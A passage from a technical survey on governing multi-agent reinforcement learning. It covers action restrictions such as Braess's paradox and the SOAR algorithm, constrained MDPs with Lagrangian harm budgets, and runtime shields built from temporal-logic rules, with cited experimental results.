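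If a link that takes no time to cross now joins the midpoints of the two routes, drivers can use both narrow roads. With ten cars, a narrow road never takes more than 10 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and each journey takes $10+10=20$ minutes. Closing the link brings this back down to 17 minutes.

The best arrangement would send two drivers over the link and split the other eight between the old routes, for an average of 16.8 minutes. Closing the link rules this out, but selfish drivers would not have kept to it anyway, because the eight could save time by switching to the link. Whether to close the link also depends on the number of drivers. With four drivers, the link cuts the journey from 14 minutes to 8, so closing it would be a mistake.

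Oesterle and Sharon turn the paradox into a game with two players and three actions. Deleting the tempting action raises the payoff from 1 each to 2 each, but only if the players then choose different actions. If they both choose the same one of the two remaining actions, they get nothing. If each player chooses between the two at random with equal probability, they average 1 each, the same as before the deletion, and this is also an equilibrium. Oesterle and Sharon don't count it in the reported gain because they analyze only equilibria without randomness. Independent learners that cannot coordinate might gain less than reported.

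### Effort moves to tasks that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in the design of pay. An employee divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Suppose a school pays teachers a bonus for test scores. Teachers will then spend more time on test practice and less on things the school cannot measure, such as encouraging curiosity. A larger bonus shifts more of their time. The employer may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure output well and the employee responds readily to incentives.

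Deleting an action, like adding a bonus for one, changes how an agent uses the rest of its time. In Gathering, an agent that can no longer fire its beam can use the steps it once used for aiming to pick apples or block its rival's way. Counting beam shots would not detect this blocking.

The comparison also suggests that displacement is unlikely when harmful behaviours support each other. If an agent can hold a corridor only by shooting anyone who approaches, deleting the beam also makes blocking less worthwhile. Harm moves elsewhere when the agent has a substitute for the deleted action, but the designer may not know in advance whether two behaviours are substitutes or support each other.

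### Social laws for robots

Computer scientists studied which actions to forbid well before anyone trained agents to compete for apples. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. They proposed a social law, a set of rules that each forbid an action in any state where a given condition holds. For example, a rule to keep right prevents head-on collisions without the robots having to negotiate.

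Traffic laws for robots on a square grid vary in how tightly they restrict movement. The strictest makes every robot follow one long loop that snakes through all the squares. Robots never collide, even if they cannot see each other, but a robot may have to travel round almost the whole grid to reach the square next to it. A more flexible law assumes that robots can see adjacent squares. Robots follow one-way lanes, give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and move in a fixed pattern inside the blocks between lanes. On a large grid with few robots relative to its width, a trip as long as the grid is wide takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

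A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a law that lets every agent reach its goals is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) add that among the laws that work, a designer should prefer one with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their abilities or goals change.

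All of this assumes that programmers obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, studies when they would want to. He assumes cautious agents that care about the payoff they can guarantee themselves. A law is stable only if no agent could guarantee itself more by breaking it while the other obeys. In the three-action illustration, a law against Attack is unstable. With $g=2$, an obedient controller can guarantee itself 2 by grabbing, but attacking would guarantee it 3. Some games have no stable law.

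*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) considers what happens when a newcomer ignores a law that everyone else follows. In its example, two obedient agents get 2 each when they meet, but the newcomer gets 10 from meeting an obedient agent, which loses 10. The proposed remedy is to build some agents that punish offenders, so that an offender loses 5 or more when it meets one. If a share $p$ of the newcomer's opponents punish it, its average payoff is at most $10-15p$, which falls below the 2 it could get by obeying once $p$ is above roughly 53%.

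When a designer deletes an action from a simulator, nobody has to punish agents for taking it, because they can't. A designer who controls only some of the agents, or only publishes the rules, does not have this advantage.

### Computing the best restriction

Oesterle and Sharon require the designer to apply the same restriction to every player. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the designer could dictate the outcome by leaving each player only one permitted action. Under this requirement, they search for the restriction whose worst equilibrium is best.

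The SOAR algorithm handles continuous actions, such as the quantity a firm produces. It starts with every action permitted and finds the worst equilibrium. For each action that players use in that equilibrium, it creates a candidate restriction by cutting out a small interval around the action. It then repeats the process on each candidate until there is nothing left to cut, and returns the best restriction it has found. The search can skip any restriction that leaves the current worst equilibrium intact, because it cannot be an improvement.

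SOAR provably finds an optimal restriction if its cuts are small enough, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Every restricted game must have an equilibrium, and a subroutine must find the worst one. In practice, this requires knowing all the players' payoff functions. More complex games with limits on whole policies may have no equilibrium. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) identifies some cases where one is guaranteed, including games in which all agents receive the same payoff, if any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

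Oesterle and Sharon tested SOAR on a version of Braess's paradox and on the Cournot game, a standard model of competition between two firms. Each firm chooses a quantity $q_i$, and the price falls as they produce more. With a production cost of 12 per unit, firm $i$ earns

$$u_i=q_i\,(120-q_1-q_2-12)$$

Without restrictions, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If neither may make more than 27, each earns 1,458. SOAR found that the designer can get the same result by deleting only the quantities between about 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108. Earnings rose by about 12.5% across markets of many sizes, as theory predicts. In the traffic game, restrictions helped only for a middle range of road conditions, because outside that range the selfish choice was already the best one for the group.

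The narrower ban on quantities works because the only increases it permits are too large to raise a firm's profit. When its rival makes 27, a firm would like to make 40.5, but the closest permitted quantities are 27 and 54, and both earn it 1,458. This leaves the designer no room for error. If the forbidden band mistakenly ends at 53, one firm earns 1,484 by making 53, while the other can do no better than make 27 and earn 756. Their total is 2,240, well below the 2,592 they earned with no restriction. A plain cap forbids more quantities but is much less sensitive to error, since setting it at 28 instead of 27 lowers each firm's profit by only 2.

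The gain in this game also depends on whose welfare is counted, because the social utility includes the firms' profits but not the buyers' losses. The algorithm's solution cuts production from 36 to 27 units per firm, which is the output a cartel would choose, and raises the price from 48 to 66.

### Road closures compared with tolls

A designer can also leave every action available and charge for the harmful ones. Oesterle and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated traffic. They first used a network that combines two Braess paradoxes, with different start and end points, to show that no single road closure is right for all traffic. The table gives the travel time for whichever journey makes up most of the traffic.

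| Roads closed | First journey | Second journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| One | 15 | 26 |
| Two | 18 | 24 |

The closure that is best for the first journey slows down the second, so the designer has to watch demand and change the closures when it shifts. The best closures are also hard to find. The study cites a proof by Tim Roughgarden that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can guarantee a result within a factor of $n/2$ of the best (a factor of 30 for 60 junctions) for every network with $n$ junctions.

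The main experiments therefore used closures already known to help. Simulated drivers chose the shortest path at each junction, with either no intervention, closures, or a toll on each road proportional to its congestion delay. Drivers differed in how much they minded paying. On a random network of 59 junctions, closures and tolls each cut the average travel time by about 3%. On a family of networks built from Braess's original, closures did better than tolls by a few percentage points.

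Closures and tolls differed more in which drivers lost time. Under closures, travel time hardly depended on how much a driver minded paying. Under tolls on the random network, drivers who minded more had longer journeys because they took detours to avoid the charge. On some of the Braess networks, drivers who minded less lost time instead.

The comparison favours closures in some respects. The researchers picked the random network because closing one of its roads helps, and they supplied the right closures in advance, whereas the tolls had to respond to congestion as it arose. In Braess's network, the link that causes the problem does not slow down as more drivers use it, so a toll based on congestion cannot charge for it directly. The study shows that a deletion can work as well as a toll when the designer knows what to delete, without treating drivers differently according to their attitude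 to money.

### Restrictions that are themselves learned

If the designer doesn't know the payoffs, a program can try out restrictions and keep those that work. Oesterle's doctoral thesis, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), develops several ways of doing this. Oesterle does not expect an efficient method for the general problem. The agents adapt to each new restriction, so the program is learning about a system that keeps changing.

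*Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, 2022) has the experiment with the most complex learning. Agents sit in a circle, see only their immediate neighbours and play one card each per step. An agent gets a reward when its card matches both neighbours' cards. A separate learning program, called the governance, observes all the cards and sets which cards each agent may play. It gets a reward only when the whole circle matches, and it has no access to the agents' rewards or policies.

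With 5 agents and 3 cards, unrestricted agents did fairly well. With 15 agents and 7 cards, unrestricted agents never got the whole circle to match, while agents under learned restrictions often did. With 20 agents and 10 cards, restricted agents succeeded in more than 15 to 20% of steps in only four runs out of ten. The governance could have dictated every move by permitting one card at a time, but in the largest setting it left about half of the cards open, which let the agents use the information they had about their neighbours.

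This result is encouraging for coordination but provides little evidence about conflict, because the agents and the governance had nearly the same goal. The researchers leave conflicting goals to future work. An agent that gains from attacking would have a reason to look for harmful actions the current restriction still allows, and the governance could forbid them only after discovering them.

### What the designer needs to know

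To predict what a deletion will do, a designer needs to know the payoffs of actions that the agents are not currently taking. Observing the agents before the deletion may not reveal these payoffs. In the three-action illustration, both controllers attack before the deletion, so their records contain almost nothing about what happens when both grab. Occasional exploration by one controller would not reveal this either, because Grab and Share both earn 0 against an attacker in all three cases. The cases therefore look identical until Attack is deleted, after which the joint payoff is 4, 1 or 6, depending on the case.

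A designer who expects the controllers to share could therefore find that they get a sixth of the expected payoff, which is half of what they got by fighting. The designer could discover this beforehand by retraining the agents in simulation without the action, but only if the simulated payoffs are close to the real ones.

If the substitute is worse, the designer can delete that too. In the illustration, removing both Attack and Grab guarantees a joint payoff of 6 but leaves the controllers with nothing to decide. The commons game has no separate action to remove, because an agent strips a patch with the same moves it uses to harvest with restraint. A designer could instead forbid agents to enter a square that holds the last apple in a patch, but would first have to know that taking that apple causes the damage.

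## Budgets on harm: constrained Markov decision processes

Deleting an action is all or nothing, and neither extreme suited the commons game. A designer who would accept a few hits can leave the beam in place and use a constrained MDP to limit how much harm each agent does with it. Every step then brings a cost as well as a reward. In a beam game, the cost could be 1 whenever the agent hits a rival and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

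$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. With $d=5$, the agent may hit its rivals five times per episode on average.

### Turning the budget into a price

Learning algorithms are built to maximise a single number, so the usual approach combines reward and cost using a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$. The result is called the Lagrangian:

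$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for why this works. Suppose that for each policy, $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes $L$ smallest. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ drives $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest $L$ is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

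In practice, the training program adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn. It runs some episodes, changes the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_C$ is the average cost measured in those episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the budget is five hits, $\eta$ is 0.02 and the agent averages 15 hits. Each update then adds 0.2 to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, after three updates each hit subtracts 0.6 from the agent's reward, so a hit is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 0.6 extra apples. If the agent overcorrects to three hits, the next update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.04 and a few attacks become worthwhile again.

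The multiplier is in effect a penalty for each hit, so the agent first gives up the hits that gain it the fewest apples. The remaining hits gain it the most apples, and they may also harm their targets the most.

The weight on cost can also adjust too slowly or be too high. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents to control a simulated robot under a speed limit and to fight battles in the video game StarCraft, where the cost was lost units. On a robot task with a tight cost limit, the weight rose too slowly and the team exceeded the limit. With a step size ten times larger, the team met the limit but earned less reward. On a StarCraft task, the researchers fixed the weight so that cost counted five times as much as reward, and the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

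### An average permits rare severe harm

A budget on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. An agent that lands no hits in 19 episodes and 100 in the twentieth still averages five. Evaluations that average cost can also miss a single bad episode. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for single agents, averages cost over 128 episodes and counts a policy as safe if the result is below 25. If the task allowed it, a policy with no cost in 127 episodes and a cost of 3,000 in the other would pass with an average of 23.4.

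A stricter rule applies at every step. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, write it as $h(x_t)\ge 0$ for all $t$, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ is negative whenever the state breaks the limit. A state can satisfy this rule even when a later violation is unavoidable, as when a car heading for a wall is already too close to brake in time. The agents therefore have to stay inside a smaller set of states from which they can remain safe indefinitely, which control engineers call a controlled invariant set. Li and Azizan's method, MADAC, trains two policies for each agent. The first is trained only for safety and is used to estimate the set. The second is trained for reward, using actions that keep the team inside the set.

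For the beam, a designer could add the number of hits an agent is still allowed to the state and require that it never fall below zero. That would turn an average of five into a hard cap. One of the methods that *CRAX* tests similarly adds a safety budget to the observed state.

Agents can still do harm while they are learning. The penalty rises only after the program has measured harm above the budget, and MADAC has to learn where the safe set lies. When Li and Azizan trained a simulated running robot with a speed limit, MADAC and a penalty-based method both first learned to run fast, going far over the limit, and slowed down later. This is harmless in a simulator, but physical equipment would need another safeguard during training, such as a shield that checks each action before it takes effect.

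### When one agent's budget depends on the others

In a constrained Markov game, each agent $i$ has its own reward, cost and budget $d_i$. Its cost can depend on what the other agents do, and so can the set of policies that keep it within budget. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, define this feasible set in terms of the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$:

$$F_i(\pi_{-i})=\{\pi_i : J_C^i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\le d_i\}$$

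In a generalised Nash equilibrium, every agent is within its budget, and none can get more reward by switching to another policy in its feasible set. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the policies open to an agent can depend on what the other agents do.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved that an equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, each agent can always get strictly below its budget, whatever fixed policies the others follow. A budget on the hits an agent lands satisfies this condition because the agent can hold its fire, but a budget on the group's total hits does not, because the others may already have used it up. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) pointed out that violations by some players can leave others with no permitted choice. They proved that an equilibrium can still exist in a class of one-shot games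 where all players face the same constraints.

An equilibrium may be very unequal, though. Suppose two agents share a budget of ten hits and each always gains by landing another. Any split that adds up to ten is then an equilibrium, because neither agent can do better without breaking the budget. This includes five each, but also ten for one agent and none for the other. Nothing in the budget favours the equal split, so an agent that learns to fire early could land all ten.

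Penalising both agents does not determine the split either. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) shows that, in a class of control problems with linear constraints, a generalised equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which a penalty term in each player's cost function replaces the constraint. If a hit is worth half an apple to both agents, a penalty of half an apple per hit makes each indifferent to firing, so every split remains possible.

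### Results from teams with a shared reward

Most experiments with budgets involve teams. Gu and colleagues' 2021 work is the standard point of comparison. In it, each agent controlled some joints of a simulated robot. All received the same reward, such as for moving forward, but each had its own costs, such as for touching a wall.

Their first method, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for a small policy change that increases the team's reward and keeps its own predicted cost within budget, taking into account the changes the others have just made. The second, MAPPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a weighted penalty for cost from the reward. Gu and colleagues proved that an idealised version of MACPO improves the reward and respects the budgets at every update, but the practical version relies on approximations and can exceed them. Over five training runs per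 task, both methods brought costs down to zero or nearly zero, while three methods without constraints far exceeded the limits. HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods, had the highest reward throughout.

The two older methods did less well in later comparisons. In Li and Azizan's tests on six robot tasks, MACPO struggled to learn a policy without violations even on the simplest robot, and MADAC earned much more reward than either older method. In *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), three simulated robots had to push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the package arrived without touching the obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

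| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (MAPPO) | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 | 16.2 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian did no better overall than a method that ignored the constraint. It avoided contact in 33% of episodes, compared with 10% for the other method, but reached the goal in only 34%, compared with 76%. SafeDiSTL did much better with one obstacle, but with three, its package touched something in more than 80% of episodes. Each team compared its own method with older ones on tasks it had chosen, which may explain part of MACPO's decline since 2021.

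Shmueli and Shperberg's method learns a simulator of the task and trains mostly inside it, so it needs less real experience. In StarCraft, they compared it with Gu and colleagues' two methods on 24 combinations of task and casualty limit. With equal experience, the new method had fewer casualties on 23 of them and won more battles on 22. But no method met a limit of zero casualties, and the new one met only five of the 12 limits above zero.

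These results provide little evidence about conflict between learning agents, because everyone on a team gets the same reward, so a robot that obstructs a teammate also lowers its own score. The budgets limit recklessness in pursuit of a shared goal, whereas an agent in the commons game attacks because it gains when its rival loses.

### Budgets for agents that compete

Research on competing agents under budgets consists mostly of proofs. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two players in a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses. The sum of the players' expected costs must not exceed a shared budget $b$, and neither player knows in advance how its actions affect its state. The researchers' algorithm raises the penalty on costs as violations accumulate, and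 they proved that the total excess over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. With four times as many episodes, the bound on the average excess per episode halves.

This guarantee holds for opponents, but it does not cover a beam fight, because the proof assumes that each player's actions change only its own state, and a beam removes another player from play. The measure of violation also lets episodes under budget cancel out episodes over it. The players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the game cannot be used to test whether a budget leaves the group better or worse off.

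Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, designed rules by which self-interested players gradually adjust their choices toward an equilibrium. They proved that players who start within a shared constraint stay within it throughout. This removes one weakness of the price loop, that players can violate the constraint before they reach equilibrium, though the equilibrium can still be bad for some players.

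### Sixty permitted hits

Individual harm budgets add up across a group. Suppose each of the 12 agents in the commons game may land five hits per 1,000-step episode, and each hit removes an agent for 25 steps. Without any agent exceeding its budget, the group can land $12\times5=60$ hits, which remove $60\times25=1{,}500$ of its 12,000 agent-steps, or 12.5%.

The loss can be concentrated on one agent. Eight rivals can deliver the 40 hits needed to keep an agent out for the whole episode without any of them exceeding its budget of five, and the victim would earn almost nothing. This becomes easier in a larger group, because each new member brings five more hits that could fall on the same target.

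Averaging costs over the team, as Shmueli and Shperberg do, would also allow one agent to land all 60 hits while the other eleven landed none, because the average would still be five. A designer could instead allow each agent to *receive* at most five hits, so that none would lose more than 125 steps. The total loss could still reach 12.5%, and the agent being hit has little control over whether the others respect the limit.

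### Charging for joint harm

For many harms, unlike a hit, it isn't obvious which agent is responsible. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, the cost function records a collision but not whose push caused it. If only one robot was at fault, penalizing all three equally can discourage the two that were pushing usefully towards the goal, and the team may get stuck.

Zheng and colleagues divide the charge according to influence. Their program calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would have altered the violation, including any delayed effects. If $z_i$ is the size of that influence for agent $i$ and the violation has just grown by $\Delta c$, then with $N$ agents the charge is

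$$\tilde c_i=N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{z_1+\dots+z_N}$$

If three robots have influences of 4, 1 and 1 and the increase is 0.3, their charges are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. These average 0.3, so the division leaves the team's total unchanged.

The paper acknowledges that its method measures the size of an influence but not its direction. A robot that pulls hard to move the package clear of an obstacle may be penalized as much as one that pushes the package into it. This could be perverse if the method were applied to rivals. If one agent blocks a corridor and another runs into it, both influenced the collision, so the blocked agent might receive half the penalty.

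Gu and colleagues' formulation has a different gap. An agent's immediate cost depends on the current state and its own action, so if that action creates trouble for other agents later, the resulting costs are counted as theirs. They give the example of a car that runs a red light and causes a jam in which other cars become dangerous. A selfish driver would have no reason to prevent costs that count against another driver's budget.

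### Harms without a price

An agent is penalized only for what the cost function counts. Suppose hitting a rival gains the agent two extra apples and blocking the rival's path gains one. Without a budget, the agent prefers hitting. Once the penalty for a hit reaches 1.5 apples, hitting nets only half an apple, so the agent switches to blocking, which still nets one. The hit count falls and the agent meets its budget, but the rival still cannot reach the apples. To remove this incentive, a designer would have to make the cost function count denied access as well as hits.

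A cost can measure the right kind of harm and still miss part of it. SafeDiSTL adds cost for a violation only when it exceeds the worst one so far in the episode, so a package that scrapes an obstacle for one step incurs the same cost as one that scrapes it equally deeply for a hundred steps.

Zheng and colleagues also tested SafeDiSTL on simulated traffic, where six agents controlled how many cars entered a shared city centre from the surrounding regions. The constraint limited the number of cars in the centre. Compared with unconstrained agents, SafeDiSTL cut the time above the limit to 0.3% and the hours that cars spent in the centre to 8.8%, but it also completed 29% fewer trips. Neither congestion figure includes cars waiting in the outer regions, where the agents could hold them without using any of the budget.

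## Runtime shields: checking each action before it takes effect

A shield checks each action against a safety rule before the action takes effect, and intervenes if the action could lead to a violation, even several steps later. The rule therefore holds from the start of training, when the policy still acts almost at random, whereas a budget discourages harm only after the agent has caused some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the construction that later multi-agent shields adapt. This construction requires a rule and a model of the system, but it doesn't depend on how the agent learns.

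### Rules a shield can enforce

Designers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as $\mathbf{G}$, "at every step from now on", and $\mathbf{X}$, "at the next step". The running example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The controller opens and closes the inlet valve and, to limit wear, must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the part of the rule about closing is

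$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

A shield of this kind can enforce only safety rules, such as "the tank never overflows", where any violation happens within a finite number of steps and can't be undone by what follows. It can't enforce "every agent eventually reaches an apple", because an agent that has waited 500 steps might still reach one later, so no wait is long enough to trigger the shield. A designer who wants to protect access has to set a deadline, such as "an agent that waits at the entrance gets in within ten steps".

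### Finding the states from which the rule can still hold

The designer also supplies a simplified model that gives, for each state and action, every state that might come next. In the tank model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, a closed one lets in nothing, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. For example, it omits the varying amount of energy the tank's heater uses, which the agent learns about by itself.

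A synthesis program combines the rule and the model into a game. The controller picks actions, the environment picks among the possible outcomes, and the controller wins if it never breaks the rule. The program starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that comply with the rule, then repeatedly deletes states from which no action is certain to stay inside the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k : \text{for some action } a,\ \text{Next}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\}$$

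Here $\text{Next}(s,a)$ is the set of states that might follow action $a$ in state $s$. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region. The shield permits an action only if every state that might follow it is in $W$.

The tank example shows why this takes several rounds. If levels are measured in whole litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 or more is already lost, because it could rise by 2. With two seconds to go, a level of 96 is lost too, because it could become 98 with one second left. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to 96 with two seconds left, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. For a similar reason, the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

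The winning region is the same kind of set that Li and Azizan's method has to learn by trial and error. A shield has this set before training begins, but it needs a model. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield upholds the rule as long as the model is correct. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the model allows some later course of events that breaks the rule.

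### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking restricts the agent's actions by removing the unsafe ones in each state before the agent chooses. The task is otherwise unchanged. For a single agent, learning algorithms that normally converge still converge with a mask, provided the agent can observe what the shield tracks, such as how long the valve has been open.

Replacement lets the agent propose anything and swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action. A designer can add it to a finished policy, and the agent need not know it is there. During training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about an action it proposed but did not take. The designer can credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned. But if the shield turns "fire" into "stand still", both proposals then earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing to fire. The designer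 can instead penalise the proposal, which discourages it but does not guarantee that the agent will drop it everywhere.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield took the first safe one. In a gridworld where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions, rather than proposing just one, and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The gridworld shields used an exact model of the map, which is the best case for this method.

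Projection suits actions that are numbers, such as how far to open a valve. It replaces an unsafe proposal $a$ with the closest safe value:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a'\in\text{Safe}(s)}\lVert a'-a\rVert$$

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one keeps the correction small, but it can hide differences between unsafe actions from the agent. If 60% is the widest safe opening, proposals of 70% and 90% both become 60% and earn the same reward. The agent gets no signal to move back towards the safe range unless the designer adds a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

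### A central shield and shields for parts of the map

With several agents, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do at the same time. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first used a central shield in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. This shield has access to the whole state and every agent's proposed action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

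Their example is a corridor of six squares with a blue agent on square 3 and an orange one on square 4. If blue proposes to stay and orange to move left, they would collide, so the shield makes orange stay and penalises it. Moving blue to square 2 would also have prevented the collision by changing only one action. Least interference does not determine which agent gives way, so when agents compete, the choice of which action to change decides who gets access. In this example, the agent already on the square keeps it.

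The researchers tested a central shield and a divided one on four maps, each with two agents that had to reach their own targets. The table gives the average number of steps the agents took after training with CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes the other agent into account only where conflicts arise.

| Map | Shortest possible | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
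| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Unshielded agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map, and shielded agents had none. Raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield did not reliably eliminate them with independent learners, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

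Computing a central shield takes exponentially more work as the number of agents grows, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps. Each of their factored shields covers a three-by-three block of squares and needs information only about the agents in that block. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join another, and it stays where it is unless both shields allow the move. The resulting delay may be why factored shields were slower than the central one on every map.

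In two other tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents collided 207 times in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones. The researchers drew the blocks by hand, and the approach saves little if many agents crowd into one block.

Other shields are computed while the agents are moving. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes an online method in which nearby agents share their planned routes for the next few steps and resolve conflicts in an agreed order of priority. The method requires immediate communication and a system without randomness. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan,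 2023), the shields of nearby agents can merge. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. For example, a shield that checks five steps ahead could allow an action that makes failure unavoidable at the sixth.

### Separate shields without communication

Suppose two agents stand on either side of an empty square, and each can enter it or wait. The only unsafe combination is both entering, so a central shield can permit the other three. If each agent has its own shield, without information about the other agent's choice, entering is never certain to be safe, so both shields forbid it and the square stays empty.

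Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed a way around this in 2022. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes their method as starting from a central shield and picking one safe joint action for each situation. The method then adds actions to each agent's permitted set as long as every combination stays safe and each agent can still track the shield's state from what it observes. The agents need no communication afterwards, but the designer still has to compute the central shield first.

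In the empty-square example, the method could start by allowing both agents only to wait, then allow the first agent to enter. It could not allow the second to enter as well, so the second would always have to wait. This is safe, but the order in which the program adds actions decides which agent can ever use the square.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid computing a central shield by giving each agent its own shield, which relies on guarantees from other agents' shields. In their main example, each car in a line must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to keep that gap. A local shield becomes possible if the shield of the car behind guarantees that there will be no such collision. The last car's shield needs no guarantee, and every other car's shield relies on the shield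 of the car behind it. Each car needs to observe only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a central one. For three cars, one of them uncontrolled, the researchers stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, they computed one local shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The guarantee holds without communication between the cars, but the designer has to write the promises by hand and arrange them so that none depends on itself. A car without its shield would break the promise that the car ahead relies on.

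In the platoon, where the agents aimed to keep gaps small, the shielded cars had a higher cost than the best policy from MAPPO, an unshielded method that penalised violations. The shielded cars reached 26,435, while the MAPPO policy reached 16,854 by driving the cars very close together at the risk of a crash. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the shield doesn't account for the whole difference.

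The second test is closer to a contest over supply. Ten chemical production units could take material from one another for free or buy it from outside, and each minimised its own cost. Local shields, which took less than a second to compute, kept every tank from overflowing or running empty. A unit could choose what to take in but could not stop others from drawing on its tank. The shields allowed a unit to draw down a neighbour's tank and make the neighbour buy more, as long as the tank did not run empty.

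Adalat and colleagues remove the need to arrange promises in order. A contract gives each agent an obligation, and a program checks all the obligations together. The program accepts the contract if the obligations imply the overall rule and separate masks can enforce them from the start. Two agents may then rely on each other, because the program has proved that both masks work at once. At runtime, each agent must know which contract applies and be able to work out its mask from its own observations.

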